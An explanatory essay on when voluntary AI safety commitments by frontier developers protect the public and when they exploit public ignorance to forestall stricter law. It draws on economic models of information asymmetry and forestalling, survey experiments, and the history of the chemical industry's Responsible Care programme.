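# Voluntary AI safety standards above the legal minimum: when they help and when they exploit public ignorance

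## What a safety standard above the law is, and how to judge one

A voluntary standard is a rule that a firm adopts without being legally required to. The firm may adopt it alone, with other firms, or at a government's request. In artificial intelligence, these standards mostly concern the safety of the most capable models. Companies promise to test a model before release, hold it back if the tests go badly, publish reports, and let outsiders check their work. Binding regulation, by contrast, is a rule that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders.

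Much of the world's AI policy since 2023 has been voluntary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list codes and commitments from the White House, the G7, Canada and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They say the approach is flexible because companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, but warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that changes nothing. Outsiders have difficulty telling such a company from one that has acted on its commitment, mostly because they lack information.

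### Four terms from the AI industry

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For example, a framework might commit the developer to testing how well every new model can break into computer networks. The framework also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. In this example, it would state how many break-ins the model managed and what safeguards the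 developer then added.

The framework is thus a promise about future conduct, and the system card is an account of what the company did with one model. Often an outsider can check the company's conduct only by comparing these two documents, both of which the company wrote.

### From a firm's own policy to a statute

Rules range from voluntary to binding, with no sharp line between the two. A firm's own policy is the least binding, since the firm writes it, interprets it and can withdraw it. An industry code involves other firms and adds some peer pressure, but that pressure has little effect unless somebody can punish a member who ignores the code.

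Companies may face no penalty for breaking a pledge, even one made to a government. When signatories of a White House accord on AI met officials on 3 December 2026, they agreed to hire an external auditor (a body outside the firm that checks whether its controls exist and work) by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a weaker commitment on board committees to review compliance, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by 31 January 2027.

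A code can also be attached to a law, as the European Union's is for general-purpose AI. The law sets a general duty, and the code offers one accepted way to meet it. A firm may decline to sign the code, but it must then meet the duty another way.

A law that obliges a firm to follow its own policy is the closest to ordinary regulation. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Without the word "implement", the developer would only have to write and publish the framework, not follow it. Codification means turning a voluntary standard into law or, as in California, legally requiring firms to follow their own standards.

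### Above which law?

Calling a standard "above the legal minimum" compares it with what the law requires, which can be very little. The United States, for example, has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier models. At the start of December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as legislating without comprehensive federal law.

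The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced on 23 July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But one sponsor was still reworking the text at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

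General laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, apply to AI companies as they do to everyone. But measured only against dedicated federal safety law, a developer that publishes one page of test results exceeds the minimum, and so does one that delays a product for a year to make it safer. The phrase "above the legal minimum" describes both, so it gives almost no indication of how much protection either one offers.

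The baseline also differs from place to place and changes over time. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. Before that law, a company that published a safety framework was doing more than the law required. A large developer that publishes one in California today is obeying the law, and if it still presents publication as voluntary, it is taking credit for something it has to do.

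### Why firms promise more than they must

The people who run a firm may adopt a standard above the law because they are convinced that their product is dangerous, a motive that is easy to respect. Other motives are commercial. A hospital or a bank may prefer a supplier with a reputation for care, and when firms compete for a small pool of researchers, some of those researchers may only work where colleagues take the risks seriously.

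After an accident, a firm facing a liability claim can point to its safety standard as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the firm fell short of the standard, the injured party can use the same document as evidence against it.

Firms also look ahead to the rules that may come. Legislators often start from existing practice, so a firm whose practice becomes law has little to change while its rivals catch up. Or the firm may hope that no strict law comes at all. Forestalling is the adoption of a voluntary standard in order to weaken the demand for a stricter law, and economists have modelled when it pays. (It is a different thing from preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.)

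Most standards probably come from several of these motives, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each one mattered. Motive also doesn't determine how long a standard will last, since a sincere firm may drop a promise in a bad quarter and a cynical one may keep it for decades if breaking it would be expensive. It seems more useful to look at how the promise is structured.

### Used cars, car repairs and the claim that a model is safe

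Information asymmetry means that the firm knows more about the risk, or about its own conduct, than the public or the regulator does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard analysis of how this affects a market, with used cars as its example. It supposes that owners know how good their cars are and that buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. In the model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

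At a price of 1, owners of cars with quality above 1 keep them. The cars on offer range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and a buyer values such a car at 0.75, which is less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 keep theirs too, the average falls to 0.375, and the buyer's valuation falls to about 0.56. At any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2 and the buyer's valuation is three quarters of p. The valuation is always below the price, so no car sells at any price.

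Akerlof compares this result with a market where owners know no more than buyers. Every owner then values the good at 1, the average quality, every buyer values it at 1.5, and any price in between suits both. So in this model shared ignorance does no harm to trade, but trade suffers when one side knows the quality and the other has no way to find out.

Akerlof's argument about quality also applies to safety. A developer that spends six months on testing bears the whole cost, and if customers cannot distinguish its model from a rival's that was tested for a week, they will not pay extra for it. Akerlof observes that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A careful developer therefore has a reason to take less care, even if its customers would gladly have paid for that care had they been able to recognize it.

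He also describes institutions that repair the damage: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere; and licences. A voluntary safety standard can work like a guarantee or a brand, provided that the customer eventually learns how good the product was. The owner of a used car does learn this after some months. (The analogy also has a limit that better information would not remove. The buyer of a lemon suffers from it, whereas a cyberattack by an AI system may hit a hospital that never bought anything from the developer and has no purchase to withhold.)

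Economists distinguish goods that a buyer can judge before purchase, such as clothes, from those that reveal their quality in use, such as wine (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one at all.

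There is some evidence that sellers use this advantage. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a doctor's relative. The paper's own model shows that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that either the customer can verify what the expert did, for example by asking a mechanic for the replaced part, or the expert is liable for inadequate treatment.

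"This model is safe to release" is a credence claim. Suppose that one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a grave accident in a year, and another a 1 in 1,000 chance. The more dangerous model gets through its first year without an accident 99 times in 100, and the safer one 999 times in 1,000. A customer therefore learns almost nothing from a year of trouble-free use about which model it bought. The developer does not know the true odds either, but it knows which tests it ran, which it skipped and what the results were. Access to those test records would serve the same purpose as seeing the replaced part at a garage. Liability is a weaker remedy here than it is for car repairs, because the damages from a large enough accident could exceed the firm's assets.

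### Why citizens stay uninformed

If customers cannot protect themselves, voters might demand a law. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, explains why voters often don't know enough to demand a good one. Getting information takes time and money, and a rational person does it only when the benefit is worth more than both. Downs adds, in a passage from his book of the same year reprinted by DBx (2017), that a single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", so a voter gets practically the same government whether or not she has studied the issues. Suppose she would need twenty hours to read a developer's safety framework and latest system card and learn enough to judge them. She would give up those hours herself, while any better law that resulted would benefit everyone, including people who read nothing. Economists call her decision not to study the documents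 rational ignorance.

Public ignorance here means whatever people outside the firm do not know because learning it takes a lot of time or money, or because the firm has not disclosed it. The term does not imply that they are unintelligent, and people can feel strongly about AI without having this knowledge. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in the congressional elections of November 2026 called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Such a vote can push a legislature to act, but it does not show whether voters think a particular capability threshold is too high.

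Downs also observed that persuaders supply the facts that favour their side, and that they can sway the uninformed with a biased selection even if every fact is true. For example, a system card could accurately report ten reassuring tests and omit an alarming eleventh. A voluntary standard exploits public ignorance when a firm gains trust, customers or lighter regulation because outsiders cannot see how little the standard binds it. More disclosure helps against secrecy but does less to reduce the effort of reading, and a 300-page report may even increase that effort. This is one argument for an auditor or a public authority that reads on everyone's behalf.

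### Four tests for a promise

Four questions bring out most of what an outsider needs to know about a safety promise.

- Precision of the promise: could two strangers who had all the facts agree on whether the firm kept it?
- Outside verification: can anyone who does not depend on the firm obtain those facts?
- Cost of a breach: what does the firm lose if it breaks the promise, and who can impose the loss?
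- Control over revision: who may change the promise, and how quickly?

Precision matters because vague commitments are hard to score. When Wang and colleagues tried to score companies on the eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023, they found no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, and first had to break the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and that the public be able to verify the result. The cost of a breach corresponds to liability in the market for repairs. Control over revision matters because a firm that can rewrite its promise at short notice can do that instead of breaking it.

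Suppose Company A announces, "We will not release models that pose unacceptable risks." Outsiders can't say what would count as a breach, because the company decides which risks are unacceptable, and they don't see the evidence it uses to decide. The company faces no consequences for a breach that nobody can identify, and it can reinterpret the promise without changing the wording.

Company B promises to give a named outside laboratory 30 days with every new model before release. The laboratory lets the model attack a standard test network 100 times and publishes the result itself. If the model gets in more than five times, the company will not release it until it gets in five times or fewer in a repeat test. If the company releases a model in breach of this rule, it owes $500 million to a fund that an independent trustee controls. The company must give twelve months' public notice before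 changing the rule.

B's promise does far better on all four tests, but it has weak points. A company that earns tens of billions a year may be willing to pay $500 million to get ahead of a competitor. The laboratory may be lenient because it wants the contract renewed. Engineers can train a model to do badly on this one test network. The promise also covers only break-ins, so a model that helps people make poisons passes, whereas A's sentence covers poisons too. A developer could fairly argue that nobody can list every danger of a new technology in advance, so a broad promise has to be somewhat vague. That is a reason to add a general clause to a promise like B's, but a poor reason to accept A's sentence alone, because if A released a model that helps people make poisons, nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its word.

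## How a modest voluntary standard can hold off a stricter law

Between 1987 and 1992, American industry's releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40%, although no regulation limited them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies made these cuts to forestall a stricter law. The paper quotes an official of the home appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

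A 1986 act required manufacturers to report how much they released of several hundred substances, including these seventeen chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Companies could still release the chemicals, but anyone could now look up the amounts. They therefore made their voluntary cuts while the law required them to disclose their releases. Frontier AI developers faced no comparable disclosure requirement when they made their first safety promises.

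### Why firms can offer less than the law would require

The paper models a game in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution control, if any, to install voluntarily. Citizens observe this choice and decide whether to lobby for stricter rules. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the government requires a level of control that depends on how much each side spends. In the last stage, the firms produce and sell their goods.

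Lobbying takes time and money, and before citizens can lobby they have to find out what the pollution does to them, work out which remedies would help and agree on a common demand. The model treats this preparation as a fixed cost. According to the paper, it is often very high because the science is incomplete and hard for people outside the field to follow. A company can usually estimate what a rule would cost it and has few other companies to coordinate with, so the model sets the fixed cost for firms at zero. The ignorance of Downs's uninformed voter thus becomes a fixed cost in the model, and firms can work out what it allows them to get away with.

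Let *v* be the level of control that firms install voluntarily and *U(v)* a citizen's well-being at that level. If citizens decide to fight, total control ends up at *Z(v)*, each citizen spends *m(v)* on lobbying, and each also bears a share *f* of the fixed cost. The smallest offer that keeps citizens out of politics satisfies

*U(v) = U(Z(v)) − m(v) − f*.

Citizens will accept a firm's voluntary standard if it leaves them at least as well off as fighting for a stricter law would, after subtracting the money and effort the fight would take. Firms only need to match that net value, which is lower than the value of the law itself.

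Firms must also prefer making the offer to fighting. If *f* is very high, citizens stay out of politics even when firms do nothing, so firms offer nothing. If *f* is very low, the necessary offer may be so expensive that firms would rather risk government regulation. Voluntary standards appear between these extremes, where firms offer less as *f* rises.

Firms face a free-rider problem too. When the rest of an industry has already cut its pollution, one more firm can benefit from the weaker political pressure without spending anything. Firms that can't coordinate can still hold off a stricter law to some extent, because a firm will contribute when the whole effort would fail without it. But this works over a narrower range of citizens' costs than when firms agree on a joint standard.

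### An example with numbers

This invented example is much simpler than the paper's model. Suppose the public could lobby successfully for a law that gives it 10 units of protection, but learning about the issue and organising would take effort equivalent to 4 units. Lobbying would then bring the public a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily provide slightly more than 6 units, the public has no reason to lobby, and the firms avoid providing almost 4 units that the law would have required.

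If the cost of learning and organising rises to 8, a fight is worth only 2, so an offer just above 2 is enough. At a cost of 10, a fight is worth nothing and the firms need not offer anything. The three cases differ only in this cost, since the product is equally dangerous in each and the public cares about it equally.

The example leaves out an important effect described in the paper. Voluntary action changes what each side stands to gain or lose from lobbying. Once some controls are in place, citizens value additional controls less and lobby less for them, while firms find additional controls more expensive and lobby harder against them. The government therefore requires less than it otherwise would. But under a condition given in the paper, this reduction is smaller than the amount firms volunteered, so lobbying that follows a voluntary standard results in more total protection than if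 firms had volunteered nothing.

Suppose, in the same example, that every 6 units of voluntary protection raise the total the public could win by 1. If the firms offer 6, a fight would bring the total to 11 and leave the public with 7 after its cost of 4, so the offer is now too small. The firms have to offer 7.2. A fight would then bring the total to 11.2 and leave the public with the same 7.2, so the public gains nothing by fighting.

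| Cost of learning and organising | Offer needed if it does not affect lobbying | Offer needed if it raises what lobbying can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the public's cost of organising is already low, reducing it further can leave the public worse off. Suppose each unit of protection costs the firms 1 and fighting a law costs them another 1 in lobbying. If they volunteer nothing and a law then requires 10 units, they lose 11 in total. When organising costs the public 1, the firms can prevent the law by volunteering 10.8 units, so they do. If that cost falls to 0.5, they would have to volunteer 11.4, so they offer nothing and fight. The public then gets 10 units by law, or 9.5 after its organising cost, which is less than the 10.8 it got when organising was harder.

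Maxwell and colleagues conclude from cases like this that governments should be careful about subsidising citizens' groups, since firms may give up voluntary efforts once opposition becomes too easy. This follows from the model only where the cost of learning and organising is already low. If the cost starts at 8, the public gains from every reduction until it is close to zero. For AI safety, the cost is probably nearer to 8 than to 1, given how much a citizen would have to read.

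### The evidence from American states

The researchers tested the theory by comparing states from 1987 to 1992. They measured releases of the seventeen chemicals relative to the value of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. They used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. A state with many members has residents who care about pollution and an organisation that has already paid much of the fixed cost.

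The average state had about two members per thousand residents. One additional member per thousand was associated with releases per dollar of shipments that were lower by about 5% of the average. The causation could run the other way, because people who care about the environment may prefer to live in clean states. The researchers therefore predicted membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting, and used the prediction instead of the actual figure. This is valid only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership, which seems doubtful. A state with many graduates might have newer and cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to the Sierra Club.

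In the same data, releases per dollar fell every year by about 9% of the average, holding membership and the other variables constant. This common trend accounts for most of the decline, and the regression can't separate the effect of fear of regulation from that of better technology. The researchers also couldn't compare the cuts with what happened before disclosure, because nobody had collected the data.

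Some of the other evidence is harder to explain by technology alone. In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce the seventeen chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. It offered favourable publicity and some technical help, with no penalty for companies that refused or failed. Releases of the seventeen fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the public list fell by 22%. Disclosure applied to both groups, so it alone doesn't explain the difference. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme signalled a greater threat of federal rules for the chemicals it named. The publicity may also have helped.

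Pressure from investors is another possible cause. The paper cites Konar and Cohen (1997), who found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. A company might do this to satisfy its shareholders, without thinking about a new law. The data are therefore compatible with forestalling, but they don't show how much of the 40% forestalling explains.

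### When both sides gain

The paper's most surprising result is that forestalling a law can benefit the public. If firms prevent a fight by volunteering controls, both sides are better off than if the firms had volunteered nothing and the citizens had lobbied for a law. The firms must gain, since otherwise they would have chosen to fight. The citizens gain because voluntary controls improve what they could get by fighting, so the firms have to offer them more than that to prevent a fight. In the extended example with a cost of 4, the public receives 7.2, compared with 6 if the firms had volunteered nothing and the citizens had fought.

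The proof requires that one side's spending on lobbying not greatly change the effectiveness of the other side's spending. The model also assumes that voluntary and compulsory controls cost the same. If a company can find cheaper ways to reach a goal than a government would prescribe, the case for self-regulation is stronger.

However, an outcome can be better than a costly fight and still be poor. The same paper shows that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because there are many citizens and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Self-regulation can end up even further from the best level. In the simple example, when a fight would cost the public 8, it gets slightly more than 2 units instead of 10, and this counts as a gain for both sides because they avoid the fight.

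The result also assumes that the cost of learning and organising is fixed, but a firm may be able to change it. Suppose a company withholds its test results, or publishes them in a document that few people can follow, and this raises the public's cost from 4 to 8. The offer it has to make then drops from about 6 to about 2, even if it makes only honest promises and keeps them all.

### When the public believes the wrong number

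Two further assumptions matter most for AI. Citizens in the model observe what the firms have done, and the firms can't take it back. In the paper's examples of the second assumption, a company builds a cleaner process into its plant, or a timber company sells an environmental group the right to forbid clear-cutting. According to the paper, a commitment that isn't binding has no strategic effect, because citizens who understand the situation will disregard it.

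Now suppose that citizens can't tell how much a standard provides. In the simple example with a cost of 4, firms announce a standard that seems to provide slightly more than 6 units, so the public accepts it and stays out of politics. The standard actually provides only 3. If the public had known this, it would have fought and ended up with 6 after costs, so it is 3 worse off. The firms save 3 compared with an honest offer and 7 compared with the law.

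This can happen without anyone lying. The standard may contain a vague term that the company later interprets loosely. Or the company may provide 6 while a bill is before the legislature, then revise the standard to 3 once the bill has failed. Precision, outside verification and control over revision, three of the tests from the previous section, all affect whether the public has the right number in mind. If people can't distinguish a binding standard from one that the company may withdraw next month, the non-binding standard can hold off a law just as effectively and costs the company much less.

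### Do people really want less regulation after firms volunteer?

The model assumes that people give up on a law when firms do enough. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The experiments covered six possible environmental laws, including a ban on selling bluefin tuna, a ban on plastic food containers and a requirement that every new car get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

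Respondents first said whether they supported the law, and then what they would think of it if companies took voluntary steps. The researchers randomly varied whether all companies in the industry took part or only half, and whether the steps were ambitious or modest. For example, tuna companies would stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where the fish live, and car makers would promise at least 50 or 40 miles per gallon.

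Malhotra and colleagues deliberately made the shallow promises modest. They chose 40 miles per gallon because it was close to the existing federal requirement, according to the article's supporting information, although that requirement applied to a fleet's average and the promise applied to every car.

The samples were fairly large, but some were more representative than others. They included 2,374 people connected to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The public sample had 1,708 American adults, selected and weighted to resemble the population. Two samples of officials, most of whom worked in local government, had 923 and 608 members, about 9% and 6% of those invited to take the survey.

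The researchers measured support for the laws on a seven-point scale and converted it to run from 0 to 100, so one step is about 17 points. Among the Audubon affiliates, deep action by the whole industry reduced support by 20 or 21 points, depending on whether the issue came first, second or third in the questionnaire. Shallow action by the whole industry reduced it by 13 to 16 points. Among the petition signers, deep action reduced support by 17 to 19 points and shallow action by 10 to 13 points. Voters and officials also became less willing to demand strict regulation.

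So people who had been active for the environment moved by roughly one step on the scale, and a shallow promise achieved more than half of the effect of a deep one. A firm that cares only about forestalling has little reason to pay for the deep version. (The sizes are averages over six issues, and they don't show that a shallow promise would work equally well on each of them.)

The share of companies that joined mattered more than how much they committed to do. When only half of the industry volunteered, support for a law fell by 1 to 3 points among the Audubon affiliates and hardly at all among the petition signers. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect "only" when nearly all companies joined, but in the published article they wrote that they saw it "most strongly" when all of them did.

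The weaker wording seems right, because the order of the questions mattered. Audubon affiliates who first read about action by the whole industry did not reduce their support when they then read about action by half of it. Those who read about half the industry first reduced their support by 6 points if the action was deep and 3 if it was shallow. Perhaps partial action looks worthless mainly to people who have just imagined the whole industry acting. In ordinary life, a voter may hear about two or three companies and never make that comparison.

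This finding fits the free-rider problem in the model. A few companies that act alone pay for their own standards but gain little political relief, so they have a reason to bring in the rest of the industry. The finding also complicates Maxwell and colleagues' conclusion about competition law, which is that the authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary standards because coordination makes beneficial self-regulation more likely. If the standard is shallow and the public misjudges it, coordination makes firms better at holding off a stricter law and leaves the public worse off.

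The experiments also didn't test whether people can recognize when voluntary action isn't real, which is the hardest part of the problem in practice. Each question told respondents to suppose that companies agreed to the steps, then asked about the law "if" the companies took them. Respondents had no reason to wonder whether the companies would keep their word, or to look for someone who could check. The results therefore show only how people react to voluntary action they believe is real.

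### When a company's example helps a law

When companies announce a change in their practices, public support for legislation can also increase. Dana and Nadler (2019) found this in two studies of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Their paper, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, sets out two rival hypotheses. People may conclude that companies are dealing with a problem and that a law is unnecessary, or a company's action may draw their attention to the problem and persuade them that it needs regulation.

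The two sets of findings concern different kinds of law, so they conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what the companies had volunteered, such as a complete ban on selling tuna when the fleets had agreed to avoid a fifth of the waters. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. If a supermarket already sells only cage-free eggs, a voter has some evidence that the practice is affordable, and may see no reason to exempt other shops. The supermarket's practice gives her much less reason to support a ban on selling eggs.

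If this reading is correct, a voluntary standard could weaken support for a stricter law while helping to pass one that makes the standard mandatory. Some companies might welcome such a law. Dana and Nadler mention that a firm might adopt a demanding standard in order to trigger regulation that raises its rivals' costs. The public gains from such a law if the standard is good, but if it is weak, legislators may make a weak rule permanent and lose interest in the subject.

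### How much carries over to AI

The effort of learning about an issue is the part of the model that applies most easily to AI. Anyone can picture a plastic container, but judging a safety framework takes hours of reading that Downs's voter has no reason to do. In the model, when learning takes more effort, a weaker voluntary standard is enough for firms to forestall a law.

The handful of frontier developers should find it easier to coordinate than the chemical polluters did, although Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett cite a finding that voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries with many competitors. People who have never heard of the other developers may also mistake a pledge by a few famous companies for a pledge by the whole industry. In that case, the public could not rely on partial participation being too weak to forestall a stricter law.

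The assumption that citizens observe the standard fits AI poorly. People in the United States could look up how many pounds of each chemical factories reported releasing, and participants in the tuna experiment knew what percentage of the waters the fleets would avoid. But AI companies mostly promise to follow a procedure, and the safety it is supposed to produce is a credence good, which means people can't judge it from a year of trouble-free use. A similar public record for AI would have to include test results and incidents in a form that let outsiders compare companies.

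Timing is another difference, and the three-stage game doesn't model it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models how companies, activists and a regulator interact over time. In that model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. With a stable product, a two-year delay prolongs the same harm, but in AI a new generation of models may arrive in that time with dangers that the old standard didn't cover. Delay has some value, since a law passed too early may prescribe tests that soon become useless, but a voluntary standard produces that value only if somebody outside the company learns from it.

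Surveys suggest that the public doesn't simply trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between policies with varying features, and found that they generally prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. In the United States, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, only 9.1% thought that AI companies designed the regulations they propose primarily to protect the public.

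AI companies might still be able to forestall a law, even though these surveys show that few people trust them. Someone can prefer regulation to self-regulation in general and still lose interest in a particular bill after hearing that every major company has agreed to test its models. The members and supporters of an environmental group presumably favored environmental laws in general too, yet their support dropped by up to 21 points. However, the tuna question stated as fact that companies would act, whereas distrustful voters may not believe a real AI pledge.

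The closest AI evidence comes from another question in the AI Policy Institute poll. When the alternative was to build local data centers without AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban them. When the alternative was safety standards, 38% chose the ban, although the pollsters described it in the same words. The moderate option drew many voters away from the severe one. But the standards in that poll were mandatory, so a direct test of forestalling would replace them with a company pledge and tell only some respondents how easily the company could withdraw it.

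## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: self-regulation without and with sanctions

In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies with no connection to the plant suffered too, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. One of the programme's main aims was to forestall stricter laws, and a former president of the association called it the industry's "franchise to operate" (Lyon, *Regulation*, 2003).

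American nuclear operators had been in a similar position ten years earlier. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Both industries wrote rules that went beyond the law and feared that one careless company would bring trouble on all the others. But the nuclear operators had several ways to penalize a member for ignoring the rules, while Responsible Care had hardly any in its first decade.

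### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, emergencies, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified which procedures a company should have but let each company decide what results to aim for. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

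Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. At first, only a consultant who added up the results saw how each company was doing, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*. From 1994 a member could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review its procedures. The team would check that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan was good. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. By July 2000 about half of the members had had such a review.

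A company that broke the codes risked very little. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. A trade association also depends on its members' fees, and members that dislike the pressure can leave. Nash writes that some reportedly did after 1996, when the association started giving a board committee the names of companies that had fallen behind.

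In 2000 the board went further and decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance. It would send the ranking to every member, but the people living near their plants wouldn't see it. A chief executive whose company ranked 180th would have reason to be embarrassed in front of his peers.

### Which companies joined

To find out what kind of company joined, King and Lenox used the public data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, described in the previous section. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

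In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. Large firms and firms with well-known names (measured by asking MBA students which companies they recognized) were more likely to belong. This makes sense, because such firms have the most to lose from an industry's bad reputation. But firms were also more likely to belong if their plants were dirtier than comparable plants, or if they were in dirtier lines of business.

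The average firm had about a 9% chance of being a member. The study's coefficients imply that this chance would have been about 12% if the firm's plants had been one standard deviation dirtier for their size and type, and about 20% if its lines of business had been one standard deviation dirtier. So membership depended more on how dirty a firm's lines of business were than on how dirty its plants were for their size and type.

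This is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people the other side least wants. In Akerlof's market, the owners of bad cars are the most eager to sell. Similarly, a company with something to hide may be the most eager to join a voluntary programme with no outside checks, because it gets the same badge as everyone else. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because it helps a company defend itself against a liability claim. This insurance is valuable only while outsiders can't easily find out how the company really behaves.

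The same paper also gives a more innocent explanation. Dirty firms have the most to learn from other firms' methods, and Responsible Care held many workshops where members shared them. We can't tell from the membership figures alone which motive was stronger. But if firms had joined mainly to learn, they should have cleaned up faster than non-members after joining.

### What members did afterwards

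King and Lenox compared emissions in 1990–1996 with the three years before. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement came mostly from firms outside Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, so the total is a misleading measure of the programme's success. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members, possibly because campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to the companies that hadn't signed up.

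The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. Members improved more slowly than similar firms, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheap cuts.

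Companies also chose whether to join, so the joiners may have been those that found it hardest to cut pollution and would have lagged behind anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get around this problem by using the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins as a result, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If plants like this one pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is probably the cause.

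The version of the study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. All plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to nearly four years of reductions. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because it depends a good deal on the sample and the method. An earlier draft with 2,735 plants measured air pollution per employee and could not rule out that membership had no effect (95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase). Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

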